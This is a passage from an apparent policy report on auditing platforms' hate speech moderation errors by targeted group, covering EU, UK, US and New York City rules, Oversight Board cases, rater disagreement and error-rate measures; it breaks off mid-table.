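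Albert asks whether this is already audit capture, in which auditors become too dependent on the companies they examine. One change of auditor is limited evidence of that. Of the 19 services in both rounds, only X and AliExpress switched. Based on a December 2025 audit that Zornetta cites, AliExpress seems to have moved from KPMG to FTI, so it may have chosen a stricter firm. Frequent changes are not in themselves a sign of capture, and some other EU audit rules require them. It is more worrying that X could avoid a conclusion on its risk assessment just by choosing a firm that follows the industry group's advice.

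The ban on other services particularly affects specialists. Recital 8 of the audit regulation extends it to "third-party tests on the performance of content moderation systems", even if the platform commissioned only one test. The ban rightly stops firms from auditing their own work, but it also means that a company that tests Instagram's classifier for bias at Meta's request normally cannot join Meta's official audit for a year. BSR, which examined Meta's moderation of Arabic and Hebrew, would probably have faced the same restriction. The recital expressly exempts statutory audits of a company's accounts, so financial auditors are not affected.

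The ban covers services to the platform, so it should not exclude researchers who tested a system on their own initiative. Hartmann and colleagues, for example, did no work for the companies whose classifiers they examined.

### Are accounting firms the right auditors?

Large accounting firms know how to trace a published figure back to the underlying records, and a group-level audit needs this skill. The auditor has to establish which posts a false positive rate covers, whether the platform left any out and whether the total is correct. Deloitte's work on Zalando shows that such checks can expose errors.

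These firms have much less experience of judging content. An auditor needs people who know the language and the community to decide whether a post in Romani uses a slur as an insult or as a greeting. The firms' usual methods are also not designed for systems that change constantly. Solarova and colleagues explain that the assurance standard used in most audits, ISAE 3000, comes from an accounting tradition of inspecting documents, watching procedures, interviewing staff, asking third parties for confirmation and repeating a procedure to see whether it works. A control in a financial system that works today will usually work tomorrow, but a moderation classifier may behave differently after an update or when people invent a new coded insult to evade it.

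Solarova and colleagues propose behavioural tests instead. An auditor would imitate users, feed the system chosen inputs and record how it responds. Shukla and colleagues did something similar when they sent comments through AutoMod on Twitch. Because the platform must give an official auditor access to its testing environments, that auditor could also run thousands of labelled posts through Facebook's actual classifier without publishing any of them. This would test the classifier and its threshold, but it would miss the effects of user reports, human reviewers and appeals unless the auditor also sampled real decisions.

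### Other possible auditors

University teams have already produced the kind of error rates that the official audits lack. The European Commission accepts academic work and scientific publications as evidence of an auditor's expertise, so a university could join an audit, though it would struggle to carry one out alone. In the first round, FTI had little more than five months to examine X's compliance with 83 obligations, most of them unrelated to hate speech. Researchers who work outside the official audit can choose their own questions, but they need separate permission to see internal data and may study a platform only once.

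A consortium would combine the skills more sensibly. An accounting firm could verify the records while linguists and hate speech researchers judged the posts. The regulation already allows this, since a platform can hire several organisations or an auditor can use subcontractors. Each must be independent, but they can meet the expertise requirements jointly. However, platforms have little reason to ask for such an audit, because they would be paying for an examination that might embarrass them. The Commission could encourage consortia by questioning audits whose teams lack this expertise.

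Specialist firms are not necessarily stricter. Holistic AI found Wikipedia compliant with all 77 applicable obligations. This may be accurate, since Wikipedia is very different from a commercial social network, but Zornetta notes that one of those obligations concerned reporting templates that the Commission had not yet put into effect. Neither Holistic AI nor FTI used ISAE 3000 in the first round or clearly explained what framework it used instead, which makes their conclusions harder to compare with other auditors' conclusions.

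Civil society organisations often know best which insults are new, which words a community has reclaimed and which posts people are afraid to report. They also do not depend on the platform for money, although many campaign on the issues they would be auditing, and few could examine a company's databases. They may be most useful in helping to design the tests and label the posts. The official report template has a section for third parties the auditor consulted, so readers could see whether these included civil society organisations.

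The Commission is the only one of these candidates that can force a platform to cooperate and fine it for refusing. Its experts at the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency in Seville support its investigations. Unlike hired auditors, they don't depend on platforms for business, and they could apply the same test to several platforms. But the Commission investigates selected suspicions instead of checking every platform each year. Albert describes the Commission as slow and cautious in its enforcement on systemic risks, partly because it expects opposition from American companies and the US government. If the Commission ran the test, critics could also accuse it of deciding which speech is acceptable, especially if it wrote the reference labels itself.

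### The missing standard

Many of these differences would matter less if all auditors had to follow the same method. Under Article 44 of the Digital Services Act, the Commission must support voluntary European and international standards in several areas, including the audits under Article 37. In the first two rounds, auditors relied mostly on ISAE 3000 instead. That standard covers how to plan an audit, gather evidence and report results, but has nothing specific to content moderation.

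During the consultation on the audit regulation, the large audit firms asked for clearer criteria, warning that audits would be hard to compare if each firm had to develop its own. The Commission chose flexibility so that good practice could develop. This was defensible in 2023, when nobody had yet carried out such an audit, and Solarova and colleagues caution that rigid rules could soon fail to fit new algorithms or unusual platforms. But a standard could leave the choice of test posts open and still require auditors to report false positive and false negative rates for a minimum list of targeted groups, to have people independent of the platform judge the posts, and to publish the size of each sample. Standards under Article 44 are voluntary, so an auditor could use another method, but would then have to convince the Commission that it provided reasonable assurance.

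## What do laws outside the Digital Services Act require?

The UK's Online Safety Act, the transparency laws of California and New York, and the EU's AI Act do not require platforms to report their moderation errors by group. The UK law comes closest, because the regulator, Ofcom, can order a platform to produce such figures. New York City requires employers that use hiring software to produce figures by group, and its experience since 2023 gives some idea of how a similar rule for moderation might work.

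### Risk assessments and free expression in the UK

The Online Safety Act 2023 requires online services to protect people in the UK from illegal content. Each service must assess how likely its users are to encounter such content, including illegal hatred, and how badly it could harm them. Ofcom's guidance treats the make-up of the user base as a risk factor, including users' protected characteristics, such as race, religion, disability and sexual orientation. Category 1 services, mostly the largest social networks, must also assess how likely adults with a particular characteristic are to see abuse that especially affects them.

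These duties concern exposure to harmful posts. Jewish users may see little antisemitism because the platform removes it efficiently or because few people post it, so a platform with low exposure could still have a high false negative rate. The assessments also don't cover harmless posts that the platform wrongly removed.

Ofcom's codes of practice recommend that large services set targets for the accuracy and speed of their moderation decisions. A service that follows the codes counts as complying with its safety duties under the UK's Online Safety Act, so large platforms have a good reason to measure accuracy. However, they can meet the recommendation with one accuracy target for all content.

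Separate duties on free expression cover over-enforcement. All services must have particular regard to free expression when they choose safety measures, and Category 1 services must publish an assessment of how those measures affect it. Category 1 services must also enforce their terms consistently, according to Slaughter and May's *OSA categorisation*. Unequal error rates arguably breach this duty, but the duty, like Article 14 of the Digital Services Act, doesn't specify how a platform should check for them. Ofcom could still specify a method. In July 2026 it began consulting on a draft code and guidance for Category 1 services, which its *Giving users more choice, control and trust in their online experience* (2026) describes as covering the free expression assessments. It has promised final versions by mid-2027.

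In one case, *Bridges* (2020), the English Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had breached a general equality duty by never satisfying itself that its facial recognition software was free of bias by race or sex. That duty binds public authorities, including Ofcom, but not private platforms. Campaigners could therefore cite the ruling if Ofcom ignored discrimination when deciding what to ask platforms for.

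### What Ofcom can demand

Ofcom can ask for figures publicly or privately. To get them publicly, it sends a platform a yearly transparency notice specifying what the platform's next report must contain. Schedule 8 of the Act lists the possible subjects, such as how common illegal content is and how the platform deals with it. The list is broad enough to cover error rates by group but does not mention them specifically. Ofcom could therefore ask every large platform for the same rates, for the same groups, without new legislation.

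Platforms have not yet had to publish transparency reports under the UK's Online Safety Act. Only services on an official register have to report, and Ofcom published the register on 10 July 2026 (Littlewood and Miah, *Ofcom publishes Register of Categorised Services*, 2026). In April, it had invited civil society organisations and the public to suggest what information its notices to platforms should require. Platforms must publish their first reports by summer 2027, and Ofcom plans to summarise them from 2028 (Ofcom, *Update on Online Safety implementation plans*, 2025). In October 2026, Ofcom was still telling services to prepare for these obligations (Reed Smith, *UK Online Safety Act 2023*).

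Ofcom can obtain information privately by issuing an information notice under section 100 of the UK's Online Safety Act. The notice can require a company to generate information it does not already have, and to let officials watch a test of its systems remotely. A platform therefore could not refuse to report its errors by group on the grounds that it had never measured them, an excuse the European Commission's reporting template allows.

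Section 104 of the UK's Online Safety Act lets Ofcom require a report on a suspected breach or a risk from an outside expert, called a "skilled person". Ofcom either appoints the expert or approves the company's choice, and the company pays. A platform therefore could not replace a critical expert with a more lenient one on its own, whereas X was free to replace FTI as its auditor under the Digital Services Act. But Ofcom can choose whether to require a report, so a platform may never face one.

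Ofcom penalises companies that ignore its information requests. In September 2026, it fined a pornography provider £30,000 for not answering one, on top of £700,000 for having no age checks (Ofcom, 2026).

### What Ofcom has obtained from X

On hate speech, Ofcom has so far obtained promises about how quickly posts are reviewed. Ofcom (2026) reported in May that illegal hate and terrorist content persisted on some of the largest social media sites. It had reviewed evidence from organisations including the Community Security Trust, which monitors antisemitism, and Tell MAMA, which monitors anti-Muslim hatred. X then promised to review suspected illegal hate and terrorist posts within 24 hours on average, and 85% of them within 48 hours of a user's report, according to News4JAX's *UK media regulator says X promises to crack down* (2026). X filed its first quarterly report on these promises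 in October.

X could keep both promises and still treat one group much worse. If users report 1,000 posts, and X reviews 850 in 10 hours each and the other 150 in 100 hours each, the average is 23.5 hours and X meets both targets, even if all the anti-Muslim posts are among the 150. The targets also don't cover whether X's decisions are right, so a quick refusal to remove an obvious attack would count towards meeting them.

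In the UK, Ofcom will be able to order platforms to use accredited moderation technology against terrorist and child sexual abuse content, but only once the Secretary of State has approved minimum standards of accuracy. Ofcom gave its final advice on those standards in May 2026. For terrorist content, it could matter a great deal whether the standards measure accuracy separately for each group. Meta's hiding of #AlAqsa, for example, was a mistake about terrorism that affected mainly Muslims.

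### California's reporting law and the First Amendment

American states have tried to make platforms publish statistics, but the US Constitution limits what such laws can require. California's AB 587, passed in 2022, applied to social media companies with annual revenue of at least $100 million. Twice a year, they had to report whether and how they defined hate speech or racism, extremism, disinformation, harassment and foreign political interference. (The legislature later added the distribution of controlled substances.) For each category, they had to report how many posts they had flagged and acted on, how often people had viewed those posts, and how many decisions users appealed and how many the company reversed. They also had to separate posts flagged or handled by AI from those handled by people.

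Even with all its provisions in force, the law would not have produced error rates by group. "Hate speech or racism" was a single category, so attacks on Jews and attacks on disabled people would have been counted together. The closest measure of mistakes was the number of decisions reversed on appeal.

X sued in September 2023. The First Amendment stops the government from forcing people and companies to speak as well as from silencing them, but courts apply it more strictly in some cases than in others. A state can fairly easily require a business to disclose plain facts about what it sells, such as a product warning. A law that compels speech on a contested subject normally has to pass strict scrutiny, which means the state must show that the law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it.

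The trial court applied the easier test to AB 587's reports because they only described policies the company already had. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, disagreed. It reasoned that the reports would reveal a company's views on controversial questions, such as whether a post quoting slogans from a campus protest is hate speech. California argued that the law only required companies to report existing policies, not to take a position. The court held that this did not make the reports commercial speech, so the easier test did not apply. It then found that the law probably failed strict scrutiny because the state could inform consumers in less intrusive ways.

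California settled, and the final judgment of March 2025 permanently bars the state from enforcing the parts of the law on definitions, policies for the listed categories and statistics, as Frankfurt Kurnit's *Xed Out* explains. Companies must still post their terms and describe how they respond to users' reports, but the law's remaining requirements give an auditor almost nothing to count.

### New York reaches a different result

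New York's Stop Hiding Hate Act also makes social media companies disclose how they moderate hate speech and other contested content. X argued that the act was materially the same as the California law (MLex, *X Corp. defends legal challenge to New York content-moderation law*, 2025), but John Cronan, a federal judge in Manhattan, dismissed its case on 26 August 2026 (Stempel, Reuters, 2026). The Ninth Circuit's decisions do not bind judges in New York, and Cronan's ruling does not bind other courts. New York can therefore require companies to publish information that California may no longer require, unless a higher court decides otherwise.

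A related New York law requires platforms to have a policy on hateful conduct. Bloomberg Law's *New York Online Hate Speech Law Clears First Amendment Hurdle* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the state's highest court thought the law was probably constitutional because companies do not have to adopt the state's definition of hateful conduct. A group-level audit could easily meet that condition because it scores each decision against the platform's own rule. But the California law also let companies keep their own definitions, and the Ninth Circuit still struck down its reporting rules.

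Under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, a state would find it harder to compel platforms to disclose error rates by group than a general error rate. The court distinguished AB 587 from laws in Texas and Florida that required general information about moderation without naming controversial categories. An overall false positive rate resembles the information those laws required. If a state required a false positive rate for posts about transgender people, it would be choosing a contested subject and making the company reveal how it applies its rules there. The state could argue that an error rate is a fact and not an opinion, and that argument might now succeed in New York.

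The Ninth Circuit also suggested that a state might require a company to disclose a sample of removed posts without explaining the removals, though it did not decide whether such a law would be constitutional. Researchers could sort the posts by targeted group, judge them against the platform's published rules and calculate precision for each group, which AB 587's counts would not have allowed. They would sometimes have to guess which rule the platform had applied, and they would learn nothing about under-enforcement.

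### Is content moderation high-risk under the EU's AI Act?

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires information about accuracy by group only for high-risk systems. Annex III lists the high-risk uses, in areas such as hiring, education, credit, policing and border control, and content moderation is not among them. *DSA, AIA, and LLMs* (Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues, 2025) concludes that the Act does not address content moderation or freedom of expression. This is true of the Act's obligations, but recital 118 does mention AI systems built into very large platforms. It says that these systems are subject to the Digital Services Act's rules on risk, and that a platform which follows those rules is presumed to have met the corresponding duties in the AI Act. For the largest platforms, the relevant rules are therefore Articles 34 and 35 of the Digital Services Act.

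The EU's rules for high-risk AI systems require accuracy figures by group. A provider must examine its training and test data for biases that could lead to discrimination. Its technical documentation must give the system's accuracy both overall and for the specific groups of people on whom it will be used. If these rules covered moderation, a company would have to tell regulators how accurate its hate speech classifier was for different groups, though it would not have to publish the full documentation. The accuracy requirement most clearly applies to groups of people who post, because a platform uses the classifier on them. A provider could argue that it doesn't extend to the people a post attacks.

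The Commission could not easily add moderation to the list. It can add new uses only within the areas that Annex III already names, and none of them obviously covers social media moderation. Parliament and the member states would probably have to amend the Act.

The AI Act's duties on general-purpose models, such as the large language models that some platforms now use as moderators, add little. A model's maker must document how it was built, including any methods for detecting bias in the training data. Makers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce systemic risks, which can include risks to fundamental rights. But the code of practice that the Commission has endorsed concentrates on four other dangers: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, loss of control over the model, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. A maker could test its model for bias in general, but it could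 not calculate a platform's error rates, because it doesn't know which policy the platform will have the model apply or which decisions people will review.

### New York City's rule for hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 prescribes a formula, a list of groups and an independent auditor, none of which the platform laws prescribe. It covers employers that use software to score or screen candidates for jobs and promotions. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* explains that these employers must commission an independent bias audit every year and publish the results. They must also tell candidates that they use the software.

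The city's rules define the impact ratio as a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. In this invented example, the software decides who gets an interview.

| | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 400 | 120 | 30% | 1.00 |
| Women | 300 | 60 | 20% | 0.67 |

Women were two thirds as likely as men to get an interview. If the software produces scores instead of selections, auditors use the share of each group that scored above the median. They must calculate the ratio by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, such as Black women.

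Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. American regulators have long treated a ratio below four fifths as a warning sign of discrimination, but an employer with a ratio of 0.3 complies with the law if it publishes the figure. Other laws determine whether the result is illegal discrimination, and employers have a reason not to publish their ratios because the figures could help a rejected applicant sue under those laws.

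For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers for the disclosures required by Local Law 144, New York City's law on automated hiring software. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The missing reports do not prove that the other employers broke the law, because some may not have used such software. The law also applies only when the software substantially assists or replaces human judgement. Employers decide for themselves whether theirs does, so an outsider cannot tell whether an employer without a report is exempt or is hiding a bad result.

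The city's own checks were weak too. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit that called the first two years of enforcement "ineffective", as quoted in DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The comptroller's staff identified 17 possible violations among 32 companies where the city's department had found one, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The department struggled most with employers that did not disclose their use of AI, according to a press release republished by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). Applicants often did not know that software had screened them, so they could hardly help. The department has agreed to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations.

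### Could the same rule work for moderation?

A law on platforms could avoid the worst of these problems. The European Commission and Ofcom publish lists of the services with the heaviest duties, so Facebook could not quietly decide that a reporting rule did not apply to it, and a missing report would be obvious. The regulator would still need enough staff to check whether the published figures were right. The city's department did not manage to do this even for a far simpler calculation.

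The fixed formula and list of groups in Local Law 144 are also worth copying. However, the law lets auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. In moderation, this could exclude Roma, Sikhs or transgender people from an audit even if the platform handles millions of posts about them. A minimum number of posts would be a better rule than a minimum percentage.

The impact ratio would be a poor measure of moderation. The invented platform from earlier wrongly removes 7% of harmless posts about group A and 3% of those about group B, and misses 2% of the attacks on A and 38% of the attacks on B. It leaves up 839 of 1,000 posts about A and 911 of 1,000 about B. The impact ratio for staying online is 839 divided by 911, or 0.92, which is well above four fifths. Most posts stay up on any platform, so this ratio will nearly always look good. Using removals instead gives a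 ratio of 0.55, well below four fifths, because the platform removes 89 posts about B for every 161 about A. But a platform that never made a mistake would get a similar figure if posts about A broke the rules almost twice as often as posts about B.

The ratio fails because it compares outcomes without accounting for whether they were correct. This also makes it easy to calculate, since a hiring auditor needs only the lists of applicants and selected candidates and never has to decide who deserved an interview. To check whether moderation decisions were correct, an auditor needs a reference label for every post, including those the platform left up.

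Employers also know more about the people they assess than platforms do. Many American employers ask applicants for their sex and race, but platforms rarely know the religion or ethnicity of the people who post. A rule about targeted groups would avoid much of this difficulty.

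## What counts as a moderation error?

A moderation decision is an error only if it departs from some standard. An auditor can take that standard from the platform's own rules, the law of an EU member state or the judgement of the people a post affects. A decision can be correct under one standard and wrong under another, so a platform's error rates depend on which standard the auditor picks.

### One meme, three standards

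Shortly before the June 2024 European elections, a German Facebook page posted an image, apparently made with AI, of a blonde woman holding up her hand. In the caption, the page told people to stop coming to Germany because the country needed no more "gang rape specialists", and blamed the Green Party's immigration policy. Small print included the address of an article on the German Parliament's website about non-German suspects in gang rapes. A user reported the post, Meta left it up, and the user appealed. The case is one of two in the Oversight Board's *Criticism of EU Migration Policies and Immigrants* (2025).

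Meta protects immigrants only from the most severe attacks, such as calling them sexual predators, and only if the attack covers at least half of the group. Its unpublished guidance tells moderators to leave a post up if it is unclear whether the attack covers that many. Meta thought the meme could refer to all, most or some migrants, so it found no violation. A majority of the Board read it as an attack on all immigrants because it contained no qualifier such as "some", while a minority agreed with Meta.

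This difference in interpretation could greatly change an error rate. Suppose an auditor collects 100 posts that call immigrants rapists or murderers. Of these, 30 contain "all" or "most", 10 contain "some", and 60 give no quantity. The platform removes 27 of the first 30 and nothing else. Under Meta's guidance, it missed 3 of 30 violations, a false negative rate of 10%. Under the Board's reading, it missed 63 of 90, or 70%. The Board recommended that Meta adopt its reading for all such posts, but Meta has to follow the Board only on individual posts.

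The relevant German offence is incitement to hatred (section 130 of the Criminal Code). Bavaria's highest criminal court, the BayObLG (2025), held that a description covering several quite different groups does not clearly define the target of incitement. "Immigrants" may therefore be too broad. Courts must also normally weigh the offence against free expression, according to a ruling published by the law journal HRR-Strafrecht.

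The meme did not name a nationality, and posts with a more specific target can lead to a conviction. In May 2024 a German court upheld a €6,000 fine against Marie-Thérèse Kaiser, a politician from the far-right AfD, for posts that linked Afghan immigrants to sexual violence. Kaiser said the posts relied on official figures, and Beppler-Spahl (2024), in *Germany’s crackdown on free speech is out of control*, called the conviction an attack on democracy.

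To the user who appealed, the meme appeared to call all refugees criminals and rapists. The Board does not say whether this user was a refugee, and one complaint cannot represent a group. An auditor would need a panel to find out how the people affected read the meme.

| Standard | Verdict on the meme | Leaving it up was |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's rules, as Meta reads them | No violation | Correct |
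| Meta's rules, as the Board's majority reads them | Attack on all immigrants | Under-enforcement |
| German criminal law | Quite possibly legal | Quite possibly correct |
| People affected, if a panel agreed with the complaint | Attack on all refugees | Under-enforcement |

Article 14 of the Digital Services Act requires platforms to enforce their terms fairly, and a platform's own rules are the natural standard for checking whether it does. Using the law as the standard makes it possible to compare platforms, but only within one country, and it cannot show whether a platform was wrong to remove a lawful post under its terms. A panel of the people affected can identify harm that neither the rules nor the law covers, but users and platforms cannot know in advance what the panel will decide, so penalising them on that basis alone would be unfair.

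A group's judgement can still help change a rule. In the second case, about a Polish word for Black people, the Board's majority found it "especially compelling" that the people the word refers to consider it derogatory and harmful. Meta had kept the word off its list of slurs because it regarded the word's use as historically neutral and feared over-enforcement, but the Board told Meta to add it.

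### Biased rules and biased enforcement

A biased rule protects some groups less than others, while biased enforcement means that a platform applies a neutral rule less accurately to some groups. Auditors who score decisions against the platform's own rules can detect only biased enforcement.

Meta's *Hateful Conduct* policy bans insults about mental illness that target people for characteristics such as religion or ethnicity, but allows them "when based on gender or sexual orientation". Suppose 100 posts call Muslims mentally ill and 100 call gay people mentally ill, and Meta removes 80 of the first set and none of the second. Under Meta's rule, the false negative rate for the posts about Muslims is 20%, while Meta made no errors on the posts about gay people because none of them broke the rule. An audit based on that rule would suggest that Meta had served gay users better, even though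 100 insults against them stayed up, compared with 20 against Muslims.

Meta introduced this exception on 7 January 2025, along with other changes, such as lifting its bans on claiming that most migrants are thieves and on calling transgender people "it". An auditor would have counted leaving such a post up as under-enforcement on 6 January, but as correct from 7 January.

This also makes it hard to compare enforcement over time. In *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), Meta says it acted on less content across a range of policy areas. The narrower rules may explain part of the drop, but Meta had also decided to rely more on user reports for less severe violations. An auditor could separate the two causes by scoring the same posts against both versions of the policy. Leaving a post up is an enforcement error if the post violates both versions, but a result of the rule change if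 it violates only the old one.

A biased rule still matters under the Digital Services Act, because Article 34 requires very large platforms to consider how their terms and their enforcement contribute to systemic risks. Checking decisions against a member state's law can also reveal some errors that checking them against the new rule would miss. Meta tells users in the EU that they can file a legal removal request if they believe a post breaks their country's hate speech laws. Leaving up a post that Meta's policy permits may therefore still count as under-enforcement when measured against that law.

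### Meta's reasons and the objections

Meta argued that it had restricted too much ordinary political debate about immigration, gender identity and gender, and that people should be able to say on its platforms what they can say on television or in Congress. According to FIRE, an American free speech group that welcomed the changes, Meta also believed that 10% to 20% of its removals were mistakes. In the policy, Meta justifies the exception for mental illness by citing political and religious debate and the casual use of words like "weird".

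The digital rights group EFF supports real efforts to reduce mistakes but objects that Meta applied its new standard selectively, particularly by allowing more speech against LGBTQ+ people. This objection is persuasive because people also argue about Islam on television and in parliaments, yet Meta still doesn't let users call Muslims mentally ill. Meta's general argument for freer debate could justify weaker rules for every group, but it doesn't explain this difference.

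Critics also objected to the wording and the process. Fortune (2025) reported that Meta had deleted a sentence from its policy explaining that hate speech creates intimidation and may promote violence offline. PinkNews' *Anti-trans posts can stay, Meta board rules* (2025) reports that the Oversight Board asked Meta to remove the word "transgenderism" because rules must be neutral. The word was still there in November 2026. The Board also criticised Meta for announcing the changes hastily, without publishing any assessment of their effects on human rights. It recommended that Meta identify how the changes might harm immigrants and report on its progress every six months. Meta replied that it was assessing whether this was feasible, according to its *Criticism of EU Migration Policies and Immigrants Bundle* (2025).

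The campaign group GLAAD and two partners surveyed more than 7,000 users in 86 countries, mostly from groups that Meta's policy protects. Respondents reported a sharp rise in hateful content and said they censored themselves more. One in six said they had been targets of gender-based or sexual violence on Meta's platforms, according to 404 Media. The survey was part of a campaign against the changes and relied on respondents' memories of what they had seen before, so it is weak evidence of how much hate speech increased. But it records the experience of people whose complaints would now be dismissed in an audit based on Meta's own rules.

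### Why raters disagree

People have to apply whichever standard the auditor chooses, and they often disagree about the same post. Most research datasets don't show this disagreement. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate speech datasets, found that the creators of 78 of them, more than half, published nothing about who the raters were. In 48 datasets a simple majority vote decided the label, and in nine the creators threw out posts on which raters disagreed.

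Raters disagree most about posts near the line that a moderator has to draw. In HateXplain, one of the datasets Hartmann and colleagues used, raters labelled posts as hateful, offensive or normal. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) found that 42.6% of their disagreements were about whether a post was hateful or offensive. Raters disagreed on 67.9% of the offensive posts, compared with 35.5% of the normal ones. Classifiers' accuracy was also more than 22 percentage points lower on disputed posts than on agreed ones. If a platform bans hateful posts but allows offensive ones, the reference labels it needs most, those that separate the two, are therefore also the least reliable.

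Raters' judgments can also depend on their own group. Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025), in *ModelCitizens*, asked 828 people in the United States whether posts would be toxic to the group they targeted. The 6,822 posts were machine-written statements from ToxiGen, many with an invented conversation around them. Each post received three ratings from members of the targeted group and three from outsiders. The two groups disagreed on 27.5% of the posts.

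Raters from outside a group saw more harm than members did in posts about women, Black people, Jewish people and LGBTQ+ people. For posts about Asian people, outsiders more often missed harm that members saw. An auditor who used only outsiders would make different mistakes for different groups. Outsiders might approve the removal of a post that women considered harmless, which would hide over-enforcement, or approve leaving up a post that Asian people considered an attack, which would hide under-enforcement. The gap the audit found between groups would partly reflect who the raters were.

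Suvarna and colleagues recommend using the labels given by members of the targeted group as the standard. By that standard, existing detection tools were right only 63.6% of the time on average. But members of a group also disagree with one another. Researchers often measure agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 if raters always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as chance would produce. In *ModelCitizens*, alpha for members and outsiders combined ranged from 0.30 for posts about LGBTQ+ people to 0.47 for posts about women.

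Agreement is even lower on reclaimed slurs. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, had Black, LGBTQIA+ and female raters judge posts containing slurs against their own communities. Alpha was 0.06 for the slur against Black people, 0.15 for the one against gay people and 0.21 for the one against women. Alpha on whether to report a post as hate speech was only slightly higher when raters assumed the author belonged to the community (0.18) than when they assumed the author did not (0.15). The study had 21 raters, recruited through networks for AI researchers and given no training, so the exact figures may not generalise. Still, agreement this low makes it doubtful that one gay rater could settle whether a greeting between gay friends is acceptable.

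Attitudes may explain part of the disagreement. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of the research, cites studies in which political and racial attitudes correlated with how toxic people judged text to be, including text in African-American English. It also warns that these effects depend on the task and that a person's group does not reliably predict the labels they give.

### What auditors can do about disagreement

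An auditor should first decide whether to ask raters for their own opinion or for a judgement under a written rule. If the standard is the platform's policy, raters need training in that policy, and it makes sense to settle on one label per post. If the standard is the judgement of the people affected, their disagreements are part of the result, and a single label would hide them.

Some disagreements between raters are mistakes. *ToxiREX* (2026) describes a dataset whose raters reviewed their disagreements and sorted them by cause. Some came from a rater's error, some had two correct answers, and some followed from an earlier disagreement. An auditor could review disagreements the same way, correct the errors, and report the disagreements that remain.

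An auditor can report disagreement between raters as a range. Suppose three raters re-examine 100 posts about disabled people that a platform removed. They all agree that 60 broke the rule and 15 did not, but they split on the other 25. Precision, the share of removed posts that broke the rule, is then between 60% and 85%. If the range for posts about women is 70% to 80%, the auditor cannot say for which group the platform was more accurate. A majority vote would have given one exact figure for each group, and ranking the groups by those figures would have been misleading.

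For posts about a group, the panel should include several members of that group, preferably with different backgrounds. They could say separately whether the post breaks the platform's rule and whether they consider it an attack on them. If trained raters find no violation in posts that most of the panel considers attacks, the rule itself may be the problem.

### Legal content analysis

*Doing Audits Right?* (Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for judging posts against both the law and platforms' terms. The auditor draws a sample of posts suited to the risk being examined and writes a codebook for that risk. For illegal content, the codebook lists the legal provisions that oblige a platform to delete a post or block it in a country. In Germany, these would include section 130. *What Can Be Said Online in Germany and Austria?* (Tiedeke, Kettemann and colleagues, 2020)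 provides a taxonomy of the two countries' laws and platforms' terms, which is a starting point for such a codebook.

At least two people then code each post independently, and the auditor measures their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha or Cohen's kappa. If they disagree, a supervisory team of experts on the risk makes the final decision. Sekwenz and colleagues set no minimum level of agreement and report no test of how well coders agree. A final decision by experts also makes the labels look more certain than they are, so an auditor should publish how many posts needed one.

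Coders need to see the conversation around a post. A reply such as "yes, let's do that" may be illegal after an antisemitic proposal, while a post that appears hateful may be a response to someone else's hate speech. Coders also need posts that the platform has deleted, because a sample of posts still online contains no wrongful removals.

Some of the same researchers had already compared a platform's legal judgements with their own in *Mapping interpretations of the law in online content moderation in Germany* (Wagner, Kettemann and colleagues, 2024). They examined decisions by paid and volunteer moderators at an anonymous German platform with about 720,000 posts a month, and found "considerable divergence" between the two sets of judgements. In their view, the platform removed legal posts that it believed to be illegal and left illegal ones up. They recommend legal training and more time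 for moderators. However, lawyers can also disagree about borderline posts, so some of these differences may not be mistakes by the platform.

### Should error rates be equal?

Equal error rates protect groups unequally if some groups face much more abuse than others. Suppose users write 10,000 posts about each of two groups, of which 2,000 attack group A and 200 attack group B. If the platform misses 10% of the attacks on each group, 200 attacks on A stay online but only 20 on B. To leave only 20 attacks on A online, it could miss at most 1% of them. A rule requiring equal error rates could stop a platform from giving group A the extra protection it needs.

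Groups also face different kinds of abuse. If one group mostly receives death threats and another mostly stale jokes, a missed attack on the first group will usually do more harm. Veiled insults are also harder to detect than slurs, so a platform may miss more attacks on a group insulted mainly by innuendo, even if it detects each kind of insult equally well for every group. Sekwenz and colleagues point out that auditors must consider how likely and how severe a risk is for the groups most affected, citing the higher risk of gender-based violence that LGBTQ+ people face.

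These are good reasons to measure each group's error rates, but not to make equal rates a legal target. Without a false negative rate for each group, nobody could work out that 200 attacks on A remain online. An auditor can publish the number of missed attacks next to the rate and compare similar kinds of attack, such as explicit threats against each group. Equal rates would also be a poor target because a platform could achieve them by missing more attacks on the group it currently protects best.

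Over-enforcement can be a side effect of protecting a group. To catch more attacks on group A, the platform may have to lower its threshold for posts about A, which would also remove more harmless posts. Members of A would probably write many of those. Some of them may accept this to see less abuse, but the woman who quoted the insult from the tram may not. A platform that defends a higher false positive rate as necessary for protection should therefore be able to show how many more attacks it catches, and that it has asked the people whose harmless posts it removes whether they accept this.

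## How are error rates measured and compared between groups?

To compare enforcement between groups, an auditor takes a random sample of the posts about each group, has people judge each sampled post against the rule, and calculates each group's error rates. Finding enough rule-breaking posts is much harder than calculating the rates, because these posts are rare on most platforms and the ones the platform missed are mixed in with everything else it left up.

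### The rates for each group

Each judged post about a group falls into one of four categories: correct actions (true positives, TP), wrongful actions (false positives, FP), missed violations (false negatives, FN) and harmless posts left alone (true negatives, TN). Suppose users write 10,000 posts about each of two groups, and 1,000 of the posts about group A and 100 of the posts about group B break the rule. Suppose also that the platform has the same false positive rate for both groups and the same false negative rate for both groups.

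| | Formula | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | (TP + FN) / all posts | 1,000 of 10,000 = 10% | 100 of 10,000 = 1% |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 180 of 9,000 = 2% | 198 of 9,900 = 2% |
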